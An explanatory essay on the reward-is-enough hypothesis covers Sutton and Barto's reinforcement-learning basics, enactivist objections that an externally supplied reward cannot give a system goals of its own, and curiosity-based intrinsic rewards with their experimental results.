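# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the objections that a scalar reward cannot ground agency

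## Reward, return and the idea that a goal is a number to maximise

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is the claim that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise a single number, the reward. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed it in 2021. It builds on the older reward hypothesis, which is about goals rather than intelligence and says that anything we might want a system to do can be stated as a number for it to maximise. Some critics of these ideas think a single number is not enough, others have proved that certain goals cannot be expressed this way, and some philosophers and cognitive scientists deny that a number supplied from outside could ever be the system's own goal.

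### A robot that collects cans

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trying actions and finding out which ones bring reward, without being shown the right one. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, explain its parts with a mobile robot that picks up empty soda cans in an office, an example small enough to work through by hand.

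The *agent* is the learner and decision-maker. The *environment* is everything else, including the office, the cans and even the robot's own arm and battery. At each time step the agent observes a *state*, which here is just the battery level, high or low. It then picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (if the battery is low) return to base and recharge. One step later it enters a new state and receives a *reward*. Each can is worth 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks actions. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a complete policy for this robot.

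What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity, but with γ = 0.9 the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

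Sutton and Barto leave the robot's odds as letters, so put in some numbers. A successful search brings in two cans. A search on a low battery succeeds seven times in ten. Leave waiting aside, and end the shift after three steps. The robot starts with a high battery, searches and finds two cans, which leaves the battery low. It recharges. Then it searches again and finds two more. The rewards are 2, 0 and 2, and with γ = 0.9 the return is

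G₀ = 2 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 2) = 3.62

Recharging was the better choice over the two remaining steps, although it brings no immediate reward and a search on a low battery brings 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on average. Recharging and then searching is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Searching twice is worth only about 1.36, which is the 0.5 from the first search plus 0.9 times the 0.95 that the second brings on average (0.5 if the battery is still low, 2 if a rescue has recharged it). If γ were below about 0.48, searching twice would be worth more. Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 myopic.

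Figures like 1.8 and 1.36 are *values*. A value function assigns to each state, or to each action in a state, the return the agent can expect from then on. The agent does not know the odds, so it estimates values from experience, for instance by averaging the returns that followed earlier visits to a state. Sutton used chess to explain the difference between value and reward in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. The reward in chess is zero until somebody wins, loses or draws, yet a player senses throughout the game whether things are going well. That sense is the value function, a learned prediction of the final reward, through which a very crude reward can guide quite subtle behaviour.

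A reward can also fail to capture the intended goal in simple ways. In one exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement because a slow escape earns as much as a fast one. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze fixes this. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the outcome they want and let the learner work out how to achieve it.

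They treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the reward. An animal's reward presumably arises in its own body, and a robot's in its own circuits, but both still count as part of the environment, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it freely would have no task left. This is a convention for posing problems, though people on both sides of the debate sometimes treat it as a finding about minds.

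### Reward and utility

A state or an action can be a long list of readings and settings, but the reward is always *scalar*, a single number. In most of the theory it is also *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state or the latest transition, not on earlier history. The can count is Markov. But if the office manager wants a second visit to the kitchen on the same day to earn nothing, the reward depends on where the robot went earlier that day, which the battery level does not record. Adding a marker for "kitchen visited today" to the state makes the reward Markov again. Whether a goal has a Markov reward therefore depends partly on what the state includes, which matters when reading any proof that some goal has none.

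Reward resembles *utility* in economics and philosophy, but the two differ. In decision theory, a utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that ranking gambles by their expected utility reproduces a person's existing preferences. In reinforcement learning, the reward is given first and shapes the agent's behaviour. Utility also belongs to a whole outcome, whereas reward arrives step by step.

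Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the simplest bridge between the two. Let the reward for a step be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far:

reward = u(history with the new step) − u(history without it)

If the reward at each step is the change in utility, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Any utility function over histories therefore gives a reward, but computing that reward can require memory. If a working day has utility 1 when the robot brings in at least ten cans and 0 otherwise, the reward is 1 on the step that brings the tenth can, and computing it requires a count of the cans so far. More complicated preferences may require the complete history, which a limited agent or observer cannot store. A Markov reward requires a further condition on the preferences,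 and the work on axioms from 2019 to 2024 is largely about what that condition demands.

The textbook uses pleasure and pain as an analogy for reward, but reward is not quite the same as pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha gives the example of an athlete who puts up with painful training for a later goal. Taha also reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas did not agree on exactly how reward and pleasure relate.

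### Where the reward hypothesis came from

An early AI program's goal was typically a state of the world to reach, such as block A on block B and block B on block C. The program worked out a sequence of operations guaranteed to reach that state, and usually nobody carried the sequence out. In his slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton presents reward as a break with this approach, because it states the goal in terms of what the agent receives, without mentioning objects such as blocks or tables.

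The reward hypothesis turns that practice into a general thesis. In Sutton and Barto's version, any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the "expected" total, over time, of a single number that is "received" as reward. Sources differ on its origin. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the sentence to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017, while the historical notes in Sutton and Barto's textbook say that Littman suggested it, citing a personal communication. *Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022), a set of notes on an online course, records Littman's joke that giving a man a fish is ordinary programming, teaching him to fish is supervised learning, and giving him a need for fish and letting him work out the rest is reinforcement learning.

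The wording of the reward hypothesis commits its defenders to more than it seems to. "Expected" means an average over chance outcomes, so a policy that earns 10 for certain ranks equally with one that earns 0 or 20 on a coin toss. "Received" doesn't specify where the signal comes from, so Bowling and colleagues distinguish between a reward that the agent can compute from its own observations and one that an outside observer supplies. "Well thought of" is vague, so they had to choose a meaning for it. They took it to mean that, for any preferences of the right kind, some reward and some discounting rank all policies in the same order as those preferences.

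This is a thesis about how to write goals down, but it becomes one about intelligence if we add a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In 1998 he defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If achieving a goal just is maximising a reward, then intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximise reward and, as Bowling and colleagues point out, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Sutton drew the same conclusion in the conversation with Hanson, where he said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The conclusion does depend largely on the definition, which can't be used to predict how much ability a particular reward will bring out of a particular learner. When Hanson complained that the 2021 paper had no account of internal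 models, Sutton answered that reward was enough to specify the problem and that the paper did not cover methods of solving it.

Hanson also worried that all this sounded like behaviourism. He had grown up on B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who explained behaviour through its reinforcing consequences. The two fields are related. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* counts Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of animal conditioning among the earliest reinforcement-learning models, because it learned from the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. But behaviourists, as Sutton recalled the controversy, would not allow talk of internal processes, which his field studies. A reinforcement learner may choose actions using a running summary of its past, and it may plan with a model of the world. Behaviourists could decline to theorise about such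 things, but designers of learning algorithms can't because they have to build them.

Sutton told Hanson that he took years to become comfortable with the single number, and that he holds on to it as a "null hypothesis" rather than a proven claim. The field has been less cautious. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of the three dogmas, and Abel and Herrmann still taught it in the same words in a 2025 university lecture, *Reinforcement Learning*.

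### Three claims that go by the same name

Bowling and colleagues say outright that they are testing the reward hypothesis and not the 2021 one. Much of the debate is less careful, and a third claim often slips in without anyone stating it. It helps to give all of them names:

- The *expression claim*: one can write every goal as a reward to maximise.
- The *sufficiency claim*: maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
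- The *ownership claim*: a system trained on reward thereby has goals of its own.

The can-collecting robot shows that a reward can fully express a goal without being enough to produce intelligence. A few simple rules maximise its reward, and nobody would call a robot that follows them intelligent. A defender can fairly reply that the office is too simple and that a richer world would demand more of the learner, but the claim then becomes that reward and a rich world are enough together.

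The reward-is-enough hypothesis could also be true even if some goals cannot be expressed as a reward. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* give the example of a robot on a grid told to "always go in the same direction", whichever direction that is, as a task that no Markov reward expresses. But the hypothesis requires only one reward, in one environment, that drives a learner to become intelligent. Sutton's favourite comparison is evolution, which has produced every organism by selecting for reproduction. So the proofs in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, which cover risk-averse and multi-objective tasks among others, could all be correct without refuting the 2021 hypothesis.

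Sutton and Barto write that "All reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals", but by "goal" they mean the reward that the designer chose. Abel, Precup and colleagues frame their analysis around a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Even if Alice can write every one of her goals as a reward, Bob may not share those goals. He may learn something else, as when a robot trained to collect cans that always stand on desks learns to go to desks, and keeps going to them in a building where the cans are in bins. Bob may also follow the reward perfectly but have nothing at stake in getting it, which is the enactivists' objection.

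Animals seem to be the reverse case, since they have goals of their own without needing general intelligence. But even their goals are only loosely tied to reward. Hanson told Sutton an anecdote about experiments in the 1970s in which animals pressed a lever for food. When someone put a bowl of free food at the back of the box, the animals left it alone and kept pressing. When the lever was locked, they ate a little from the bowl, then went back to see whether the lever worked again. If food was the reward, training had left them pursuing something else. Sutton answered that we do not know what our rewards are, and that they probably include things like understanding the world for its own sake. The same may well be true of the animals. But if we can always posit a hidden reward to fit whatever an animal does, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis.

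## 1966 to 2010: the enactivist account of what it is to have a goal of one's own

Behaviour alone could not show what goal Hanson's lever-pressing animals were pursuing. Enactivists look instead at how a system is organised. Enactivism is the view that mind and meaning arise from the self-maintaining activity of living or life-like systems. Its account of goals starts from the question of whether a body has to do anything to keep existing. The tradition developed mostly separately from reinforcement learning, although Sutton has recently moved towards it. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) urge AI researchers to adopt several enactive ideas, including autonomy.

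### Jonas and the torpedo

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if it tends towards a definite final condition, such as contact with a target. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition because it keeps detecting its error and correcting its course. A gun doesn't, because although someone can use it to hit a target, the gun itself doesn't home in on anything.

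The philosopher Hans Jonas attacked this idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas thought the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who want the ship sunk. Its sensor, its rudder and the feedback between them explain how it reaches the ship, but not why reaching the ship would be better for the torpedo than missing it. An animal also has sense organs, limbs and feedback, but according to Jonas it has needs as well.

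Need comes from metabolism. A machine exists whether it runs or stands idle, but an organism's existence consists in its activity, so it must keep going or die. A torpedo locked in a shed for a year would still be the same torpedo, whereas a mouse locked in there without food would die within a week.

As Weber and Varela explain in *Life after Kant* (2002), Jonas was struck that an organism remains the same organism even though metabolism constantly replaces its matter. It can do so only because matter keeps passing through it. Jonas went on to claim that even the simplest organism has a subjective perspective and a concern for its own existence. This is a much stronger claim than that an organism needs fuel, and later enactivists work mostly on the gap between the two claims.

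### From self-production to purpose

Weber and Varela begin with Immanuel Kant, who called an organism a "natural purpose", meaning something that is both cause and effect of itself. Its parts produce one another, and the parts and the whole exist through each other. Kant contrasted this with a watch, in which one wheel moves another but does not produce it. He rejected the idea that rivers exist so that people can sail on them, but he thought an organism's purposiveness was internal to it. However, he also thought that human minds have to judge organisms as purposive, and he left open whether the purpose was really in them.

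In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, working in Santiago, supplied a mechanism. They called it *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, where those components

1. continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
2. make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

The standard example is a living cell. Reactions inside the cell make the molecules that form and repair its membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients from drifting too far apart for the reactions to continue.

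In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela described living systems as purposeless and treated purpose as something an observer adds. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, he and Weber argue that self-production brings two forms of purpose with it. The basic purpose is to maintain the system's own identity. The second arises from the first and is what enactivists call *sense-making*, in which things in the surroundings take on value according to how they affect the system's continued existence.

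Their example is sucrose. It has its chemical properties whether or not anything is alive nearby, but those properties alone don't make it food. It becomes food when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's *environment*, which is the physical influences that reach it, from its *world*, which is what those influences mean for its survival. The bacterium can't make up its world as it likes, because sucrose has to be able to cross its membrane and fuel its reactions.

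Weber and Varela argue that the purpose is really in the organism, rather than read into it by the biologist, partly because self-production is an empirical fact about cells. The rest of their argument comes from Jonas, who argued that we know striving from the inside, because we are alive, and can recognise it in other living things. This is the weakest step, because it gives no new evidence to a reader who sees only chemistry in a swimming bacterium. Barrett objects that Weber and Varela leave the notion of value ambiguous. The original theory said only what would destroy the system, and it is hard to tell whether their version goes beyond that.

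### Why staying alive is not enough

*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) addresses a related gap. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, so the only norm that follows from autopoiesis is that the system keep producing itself. But organisms seem to do better or worse long before they die.

Suppose a bacterium holds 10 units of energy, burns 1 unit a minute and dies when it has none left. In rich water it takes in 1.2 units a minute, so its store grows. In poor water it takes in 0.6, so its store shrinks by 0.4 a minute and it will die in 25 minutes. Until then it is producing itself in both places, and nothing in the definition of autopoiesis makes the poor water worse for it. An observer can call the trend bad, but would again be applying the observer's own standard.

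Di Paolo's solution is *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can detect, at least in some circumstances, whether it is moving towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and it acts to reverse any movement towards that limit. In the example, a bacterium that detects its falling store and moves off in search of sugar is adaptive. A bacterium with a huge store might survive the same shortage without detecting anything, but it would be robust rather than adaptive. An adaptive system's own behaviour therefore depends on whether its situation is getting better or worse.

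Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the basic metabolism but still integrated with the whole. A bare reaction network has no part free to respond to the state of the rest. Barrett thinks that adaptivity clarifies the link between self-production and sense-making but leaves the ambiguity about value unresolved. For example, a detector that responds to a falling energy store explains how a bacterium avoids death, but a sceptic can still ask why avoiding death is the bacterium's goal and not merely an effect of what it does.

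### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned these ideas into a test. They thought that most existing definitions of an agent helped themselves to words like "goal", "action" and "perception" without explaining them. Their own definition has three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
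- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment, and does not merely undergo it.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates that interaction according to norms that it generates or sustains itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

They tried the conditions on some awkward cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agency |
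|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person having Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming by metabolism-dependent chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts are about particular interactions, so the person with tremors is of course an agent in other respects. The tremors just aren't actions.

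Asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. An obvious idea is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look nearly the same on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by *modulation*, the system's ability to change the conditions of its own interaction. In slightly simplified notation:

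dS/dt = F(S, E)
dE/dt = G(S, E)
Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical and describe how each affects the other. In the third, the system can sometimes change p, which stands for some of the conditions under which the two interact. When the diver's legs push off, p changes from standing on rock to falling through air. The person who slips also ends up falling, but did not bring about the change in this way. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the formalism is incomplete, because a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a parameter or a variable.

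The full definition of an agent starts with a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. This last condition is called *precariousness*, an idea taken from Di Paolo (2009). An agent is a system with this organisation that also changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes. Its norms come from what it has to do to keep the network going. Philosophers call this *intrinsic normativity*, because the norms follow from the system's own organisation and not from a designer or observer.

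### The bacterium and the sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, is too small to steer towards distant food. It swims roughly straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the current concentration of an attractant with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer than runs away from them, so the bacterium drifts up the gradient.

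A bacterium swimming toward an attractant meets the individuality condition because it makes and repairs its own membrane. It meets the asymmetry condition because it changes the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it. Being carried to the same place by a current would not count. When the attractant is a sugar the bacterium can use, swimming toward it helps maintain the metabolism that powers the swimming. Swimming the wrong way is then a failure by a standard that does not depend on an observer.

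Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium can't sense the gradient's shape in space, only the rise and fall of one intensity over time. That is about as close to a scalar signal as biology offers, and it is central to the enactivists' favourite example. So their objection to reward must be about what makes a rise in the number good for the system, not about whether one number is enough.

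Real *E. coli* fits this example less neatly. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that it swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores some that it can. Its receptors respond to particular molecules whether or not the cell is using them, so one could reply that evolution also sets goals from outside. This is why the last row of the table includes the words "metabolism-dependent". *Defining Agency* leaves open how to classify a reflex that works independently of the rest of the organism but still happens to be adaptive.

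In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010), Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated a very simple cell whose metabolism directly influenced its movement. How well the metabolism was working affected when the cell changed direction, and this was enough to produce chemotaxis. The model shows that a cell's present condition can serve the function of a fixed receptor. It doesn't show that *E. coli* generally works this way. If much of the bacterium's swimming depends on fixed receptors, then even this standard example of a minimal agent contains parts that resemble a designer's reward function.

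### Why a value function does not make anything matter

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied the argument to robotics. Since the late 1980s, researchers in "embodied AI" had been building robots that interacted with the world through sensors and motors, instead of programs that manipulated symbols. Many hoped that a body would solve the old problem of how something can be meaningful from the system's own perspective, and not only to the person who built or watches it. Froese and Ziemke think that a body and a continuous loop of sensing and acting are necessary for this, but not sufficient.

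If the designer reverses the signs of the can-collecting robot's rewards, the same learning algorithm will learn, just as competently, to avoid cans and run the battery flat. Nothing about the robot makes one version right and the other wrong. A flat battery leaves all of the robot's parts intact, and the robot carries on as before once recharged, so the penalty for running flat reflects the office manager's preference rather than a real need like hunger.

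A mutant bacterium with its tumbling rule reversed would also swim away from sugar competently, but it would die, because reversing the rule doesn't change what the bacterium needs. The robot's task is defined entirely by its reward, so changing the reward changes the whole task.

Sutton and Barto's convention of counting reward as part of the environment fits the enactivist account. *Defining Agency* likewise places a subsystem outside the agent's sphere of influence if it regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole system. But Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a system optimising an externally fixed function is a model of agency, because its norm comes from outside.

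Froese and Ziemke propose two requirements for an artificial agent with a perspective of its own. The first is *constitutive autonomy*, which means that the system has to generate and sustain its own identity. The second is *adaptivity*, which means that it has to regulate its interaction with the world to stay within the limits of its own viability. The first requirement is very awkward for an engineer, who can't install a self-produced identity as a component and would have to set up conditions in which such a system could form and maintain itself.

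They also say that this may not matter for engineering. They are concerned with AI as a way to understand natural minds, and a robot without constitutive autonomy can still be useful, flexible and robust. Their whole argument is therefore compatible with the view that reward is enough to produce intelligence. It conflicts only with the claim that training on reward gives a system goals of its own.

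### Two experiments with simulated robots

Some enactivists tried to build at least part of what they were describing. In *Homeostatic Adaptation to Inversion of the Visual Field and Other Sensorimotor Disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo started from the well-known finding that people wearing goggles that invert or reverse their vision blunder about at first, but learn over days to act normally again. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had suggested a general mechanism for such recoveries, in which a system whose essential variables leave their safe range keeps changing its own parameters until those variables return.

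Di Paolo simulated wheeled robots with two light sensors and a small neural network. Each neuron had a range of acceptable activity. When its activity left that range, the connections feeding into it changed until the activity returned. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that approached lights and kept their neurons within range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during evolution. The robots now turned away from the lights. This pushed the neurons' activity out of range, the connections changed, and after a long period some robots were approaching lights again, without any reward or error signal about the task.

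The robots had, in effect, come to protect a habit. But the link between stable neurons and light-seeking came from the selection procedure, which favoured robots that had both, and nothing in the robot decayed when a neuron left its range. The robots had something like adaptivity without constitutive autonomy. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly criticise work on viability and behaviour in robotics, including Di Paolo's own, for neglecting how sensorimotor loops relate to the way an agent produces itself.

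Marieke Rohde and Di Paolo's simulation of a *value system* bears more directly on reward. Some theories of the brain include such a system, a separate circuit that evaluates behaviour and sends out a signal to steer learning. Rohde and Di Paolo evolved a light-seeking robot that also continuously estimated its own success, as they describe with Hanne De Jaegher in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (2010). The estimate worked, but it depended on the robot's evolved way of moving. When the researchers used it to steer learning, the robot's movements changed, the estimate no longer tracked success, and light-seeking deteriorated.

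This is a good warning against assuming that an internal evaluator will keep its meaning while the behaviour around it changes. It is a weaker argument against reinforcement learning. A value function also depends on the current policy, but the learner keeps re-estimating it from the rewards it receives. A reward based on the robot's true distance from the light would not have drifted in this way, but it would have been a number supplied from outside, which is what the enactivists were objecting to.

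### Does a goal need a metabolism?

Jonas thought metabolism was the defining quality of life and the source of its concern for itself. Barandiaran and Moreno also trace the origin of norms to a basic metabolic organisation. But the argument about the bacterium makes little use of chemistry as such. It relies on the fact that the bacterium's processes depend on one another, that they would stop if the bacterium did not keep renewing them, and that its behaviour helps to renew them. The argument would apply equally to anything else with those features.

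*Defining Agency* accepts this. Life is sufficient for agency when it requires an organism to regulate its interactions, but it isn't necessary. The interdependent processes could be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and movement, or social habits. Weber and Varela had already moved partly in this direction. They did not regard a multicellular animal as a second-order autopoietic unit, and they traced its autonomy partly to its nervous system. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the later theory as a set of extensions of autopoiesis, perhaps even departures from it. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still begins with protocells but continues to human autonomy.

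Dropping metabolism from the definition helps answer the objection that many goals have little to do with survival. Smoking, for example, sustains the habit of smoking while harming the body. If habits can be precarious, self-maintaining patterns in their own right, a person's norms at one level can conflict with those at another. The definition allows for this because an agent's actions need only help maintain *some* of its processes.

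Read literally, the theory now implies that a candle flame has norms. The flame vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the burning vapour supplies the heat that vaporises more wax. If either process stops, so does the other. The flame isn't an agent, because it does nothing to regulate its supply of wax or air when it starts to gutter. But Barandiaran and colleagues derive norms from the network of mutually dependent processes itself, before adaptive regulation comes in. An enactivist could accept that the flame has norms, or could demand a richer kind of mutual dependence. Weber and Varela insist that autopoiesis is more than a pattern kept up by a flow of energy, because it creates an individual with a point of view, but the argument was supposed to establish that it creates one.

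Dormant life poses the opposite problem. Some bacterial spores can sit for years with no detectable metabolism and then germinate. They look more like Jonas's idle machine than his organism, which has to keep metabolizing. One could reasonably say that a spore has no active goals until it germinates, but that would mean being alive and having active goals are not quite the same.

The case that precariousness is *necessary* also has a gap. Jonas observed that an artefact gets its identity from the people who recognise it, and that those people must have an identity of their own. *Defining Agency* builds on this, arguing that if every agent needed an observer to define it, that observer would need another, in an infinite regress. This shows that some identities can't come from an observer, but not that precarious self-maintenance is the only other source. For that claim, enactivists rely on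 the lack of a convincing alternative and on the intuition that nothing can matter to a system with nothing to lose.

Even so, it matters which version one accepts. The can-collecting robot has no goals of its own under either, because its policy is a stored set of numbers that stays the same while the robot is switched off. If goals require metabolism, changing the robot's reward or learning algorithm wouldn't give it any. If they require only precarious self-maintenance, a machine could in principle have them, provided that its activity sustained the processes that produced that activity. Whether learning from reward could ever create such an organisation is then an open question.

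## 1991 to 2026: curiosity and empowerment as rewards an agent computes for itself

Enactivists object that an agent's reward comes from outside the agent. Since 1991 some reinforcement-learning researchers have worked on rewards that an agent computes for itself, though mostly for a practical reason unrelated to enactivism. An agent can learn from reward only if it sometimes gets one. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. A new learner plays more or less at random, so it goes a very long time without a reward to learn from.

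A designer can add smaller rewards along the way, but has to do so again for every task and may end up rewarding the wrong thing, like the captures in the chess example. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent computes from its own state or learning, such as how surprised it was. Designers usually add it to the task's own reward, which they call *extrinsic*:

r = r_extrinsic + r_intrinsic

They can also drop the extrinsic part altogether, and some of the most interesting experiments do.

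### Rewarding surprise

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should learn to predict the results of its actions and receive a reward whenever it predicts badly. Large errors mark the parts of the world it does not yet understand. As it learns about one part, its errors and rewards there shrink, so it can get more reward by going elsewhere.

This is hard to apply to camera images. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will get the leaves wrong forever, although they make no difference to anything it does. Their solution uses two neural networks. The first receives two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. Leaves are no help with that, so the network learns a summary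 of the image, written φ, that mostly leaves them out. The second network predicts the next summary from the current summary and the action. The intrinsic reward is the second network's squared error:

r_intrinsic = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next state, φ̂(s′) is the predicted summary, φ(s′) is the actual one, and η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the only extrinsic reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the shortest route to the vest took 270 steps, a standard learning algorithm never found it, but the same algorithm with a curiosity reward learned to find it in every run. At 350 steps, two thirds of the runs with curiosity succeeded. Replacing the prediction errors with random numbers did not help, so the improvement depended on the prediction errors themselves.

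They also trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. It got no further because it kept falling into a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump, so it had no evidence that the level continued on the other side.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents trained on curiosity alone, and the researchers used the game score only to measure the result. Curious agents using the action-predicting features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a larger training run on Mario, the agent reached 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke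 the emulator.

The researchers had also removed the signal that a game was over, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, dying only sent the agents back to the beginning. They still learned to avoid it, because they had seen the beginning many times and could predict it well, so they earned little reward there.

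Beating random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so often because game designers build games to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the results depend as much on the design of games as on curiosity, and warehouses and hospital wards are not designed that way.

### The noisy television

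Some things stay unpredictable however much an agent learns. Suppose a television has a button that switches to a random one of 32 channels, and the intrinsic reward is the *surprisal* of each event, −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it. Even an agent with a perfect model of the television gets log₂ 32 = 5 bits of reward for every press, forever, so it has no reason to do anything else.

Burda and colleagues put such a television into a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room furthest from the start. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. Learning slowed drastically when the maze had the television and agents had an added action for changing the channel, although some runs eventually reached the goal. The features that screen out leaves don't work on this television, because the agent's own action changes the picture.

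One remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the reduction in error, rather than error. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991 too, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed it for robots that explore by themselves. In its simplest form, for situations of a similar kind,

r_intrinsic = (average error a while ago) − (average error now)

The agent gets no reward from the television if its average error was 0.9 a while ago and is still 0.9. It also gets none from a light switch it has already mastered, where the error was 0.01 both times. It gets a reward of 0.2 from a ball whose bounces it is starting to predict, because its error has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. This is close to what we want from curiosity, but it requires the agent to track its own improvement in every kind of situation. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do that in their setting.

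Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheaper way round the problem. They took a neural network with random weights, f, and never trained it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output for whatever the agent sees, and the reward is its error:

r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f is meaningless in itself, but neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so a large error indicates that the observation x is new. Chance plays no part, since f always gives the same output for the same picture. The agent no longer has to predict which channel will come up, only what f outputs for the channel now showing, so its errors on a television with 32 channels become small once it has seen them all.

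The researchers compared this bonus with a standard algorithm that had no bonus and with one that used errors in predicting the next observation. All three also received the game score. These are average final scores:

| Game | Random-network bonus | No bonus | Next-observation bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
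| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The agent with the next-observation bonus scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge because of an unintended version of the noisy-television problem. To stop agents from memorising fixed sequences of actions, the researchers had made the controls "sticky", so the game sometimes repeated the previous action. An agent next to a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through. This unpredictability kept earning the agent its bonus, so it went back and forth between two rooms.

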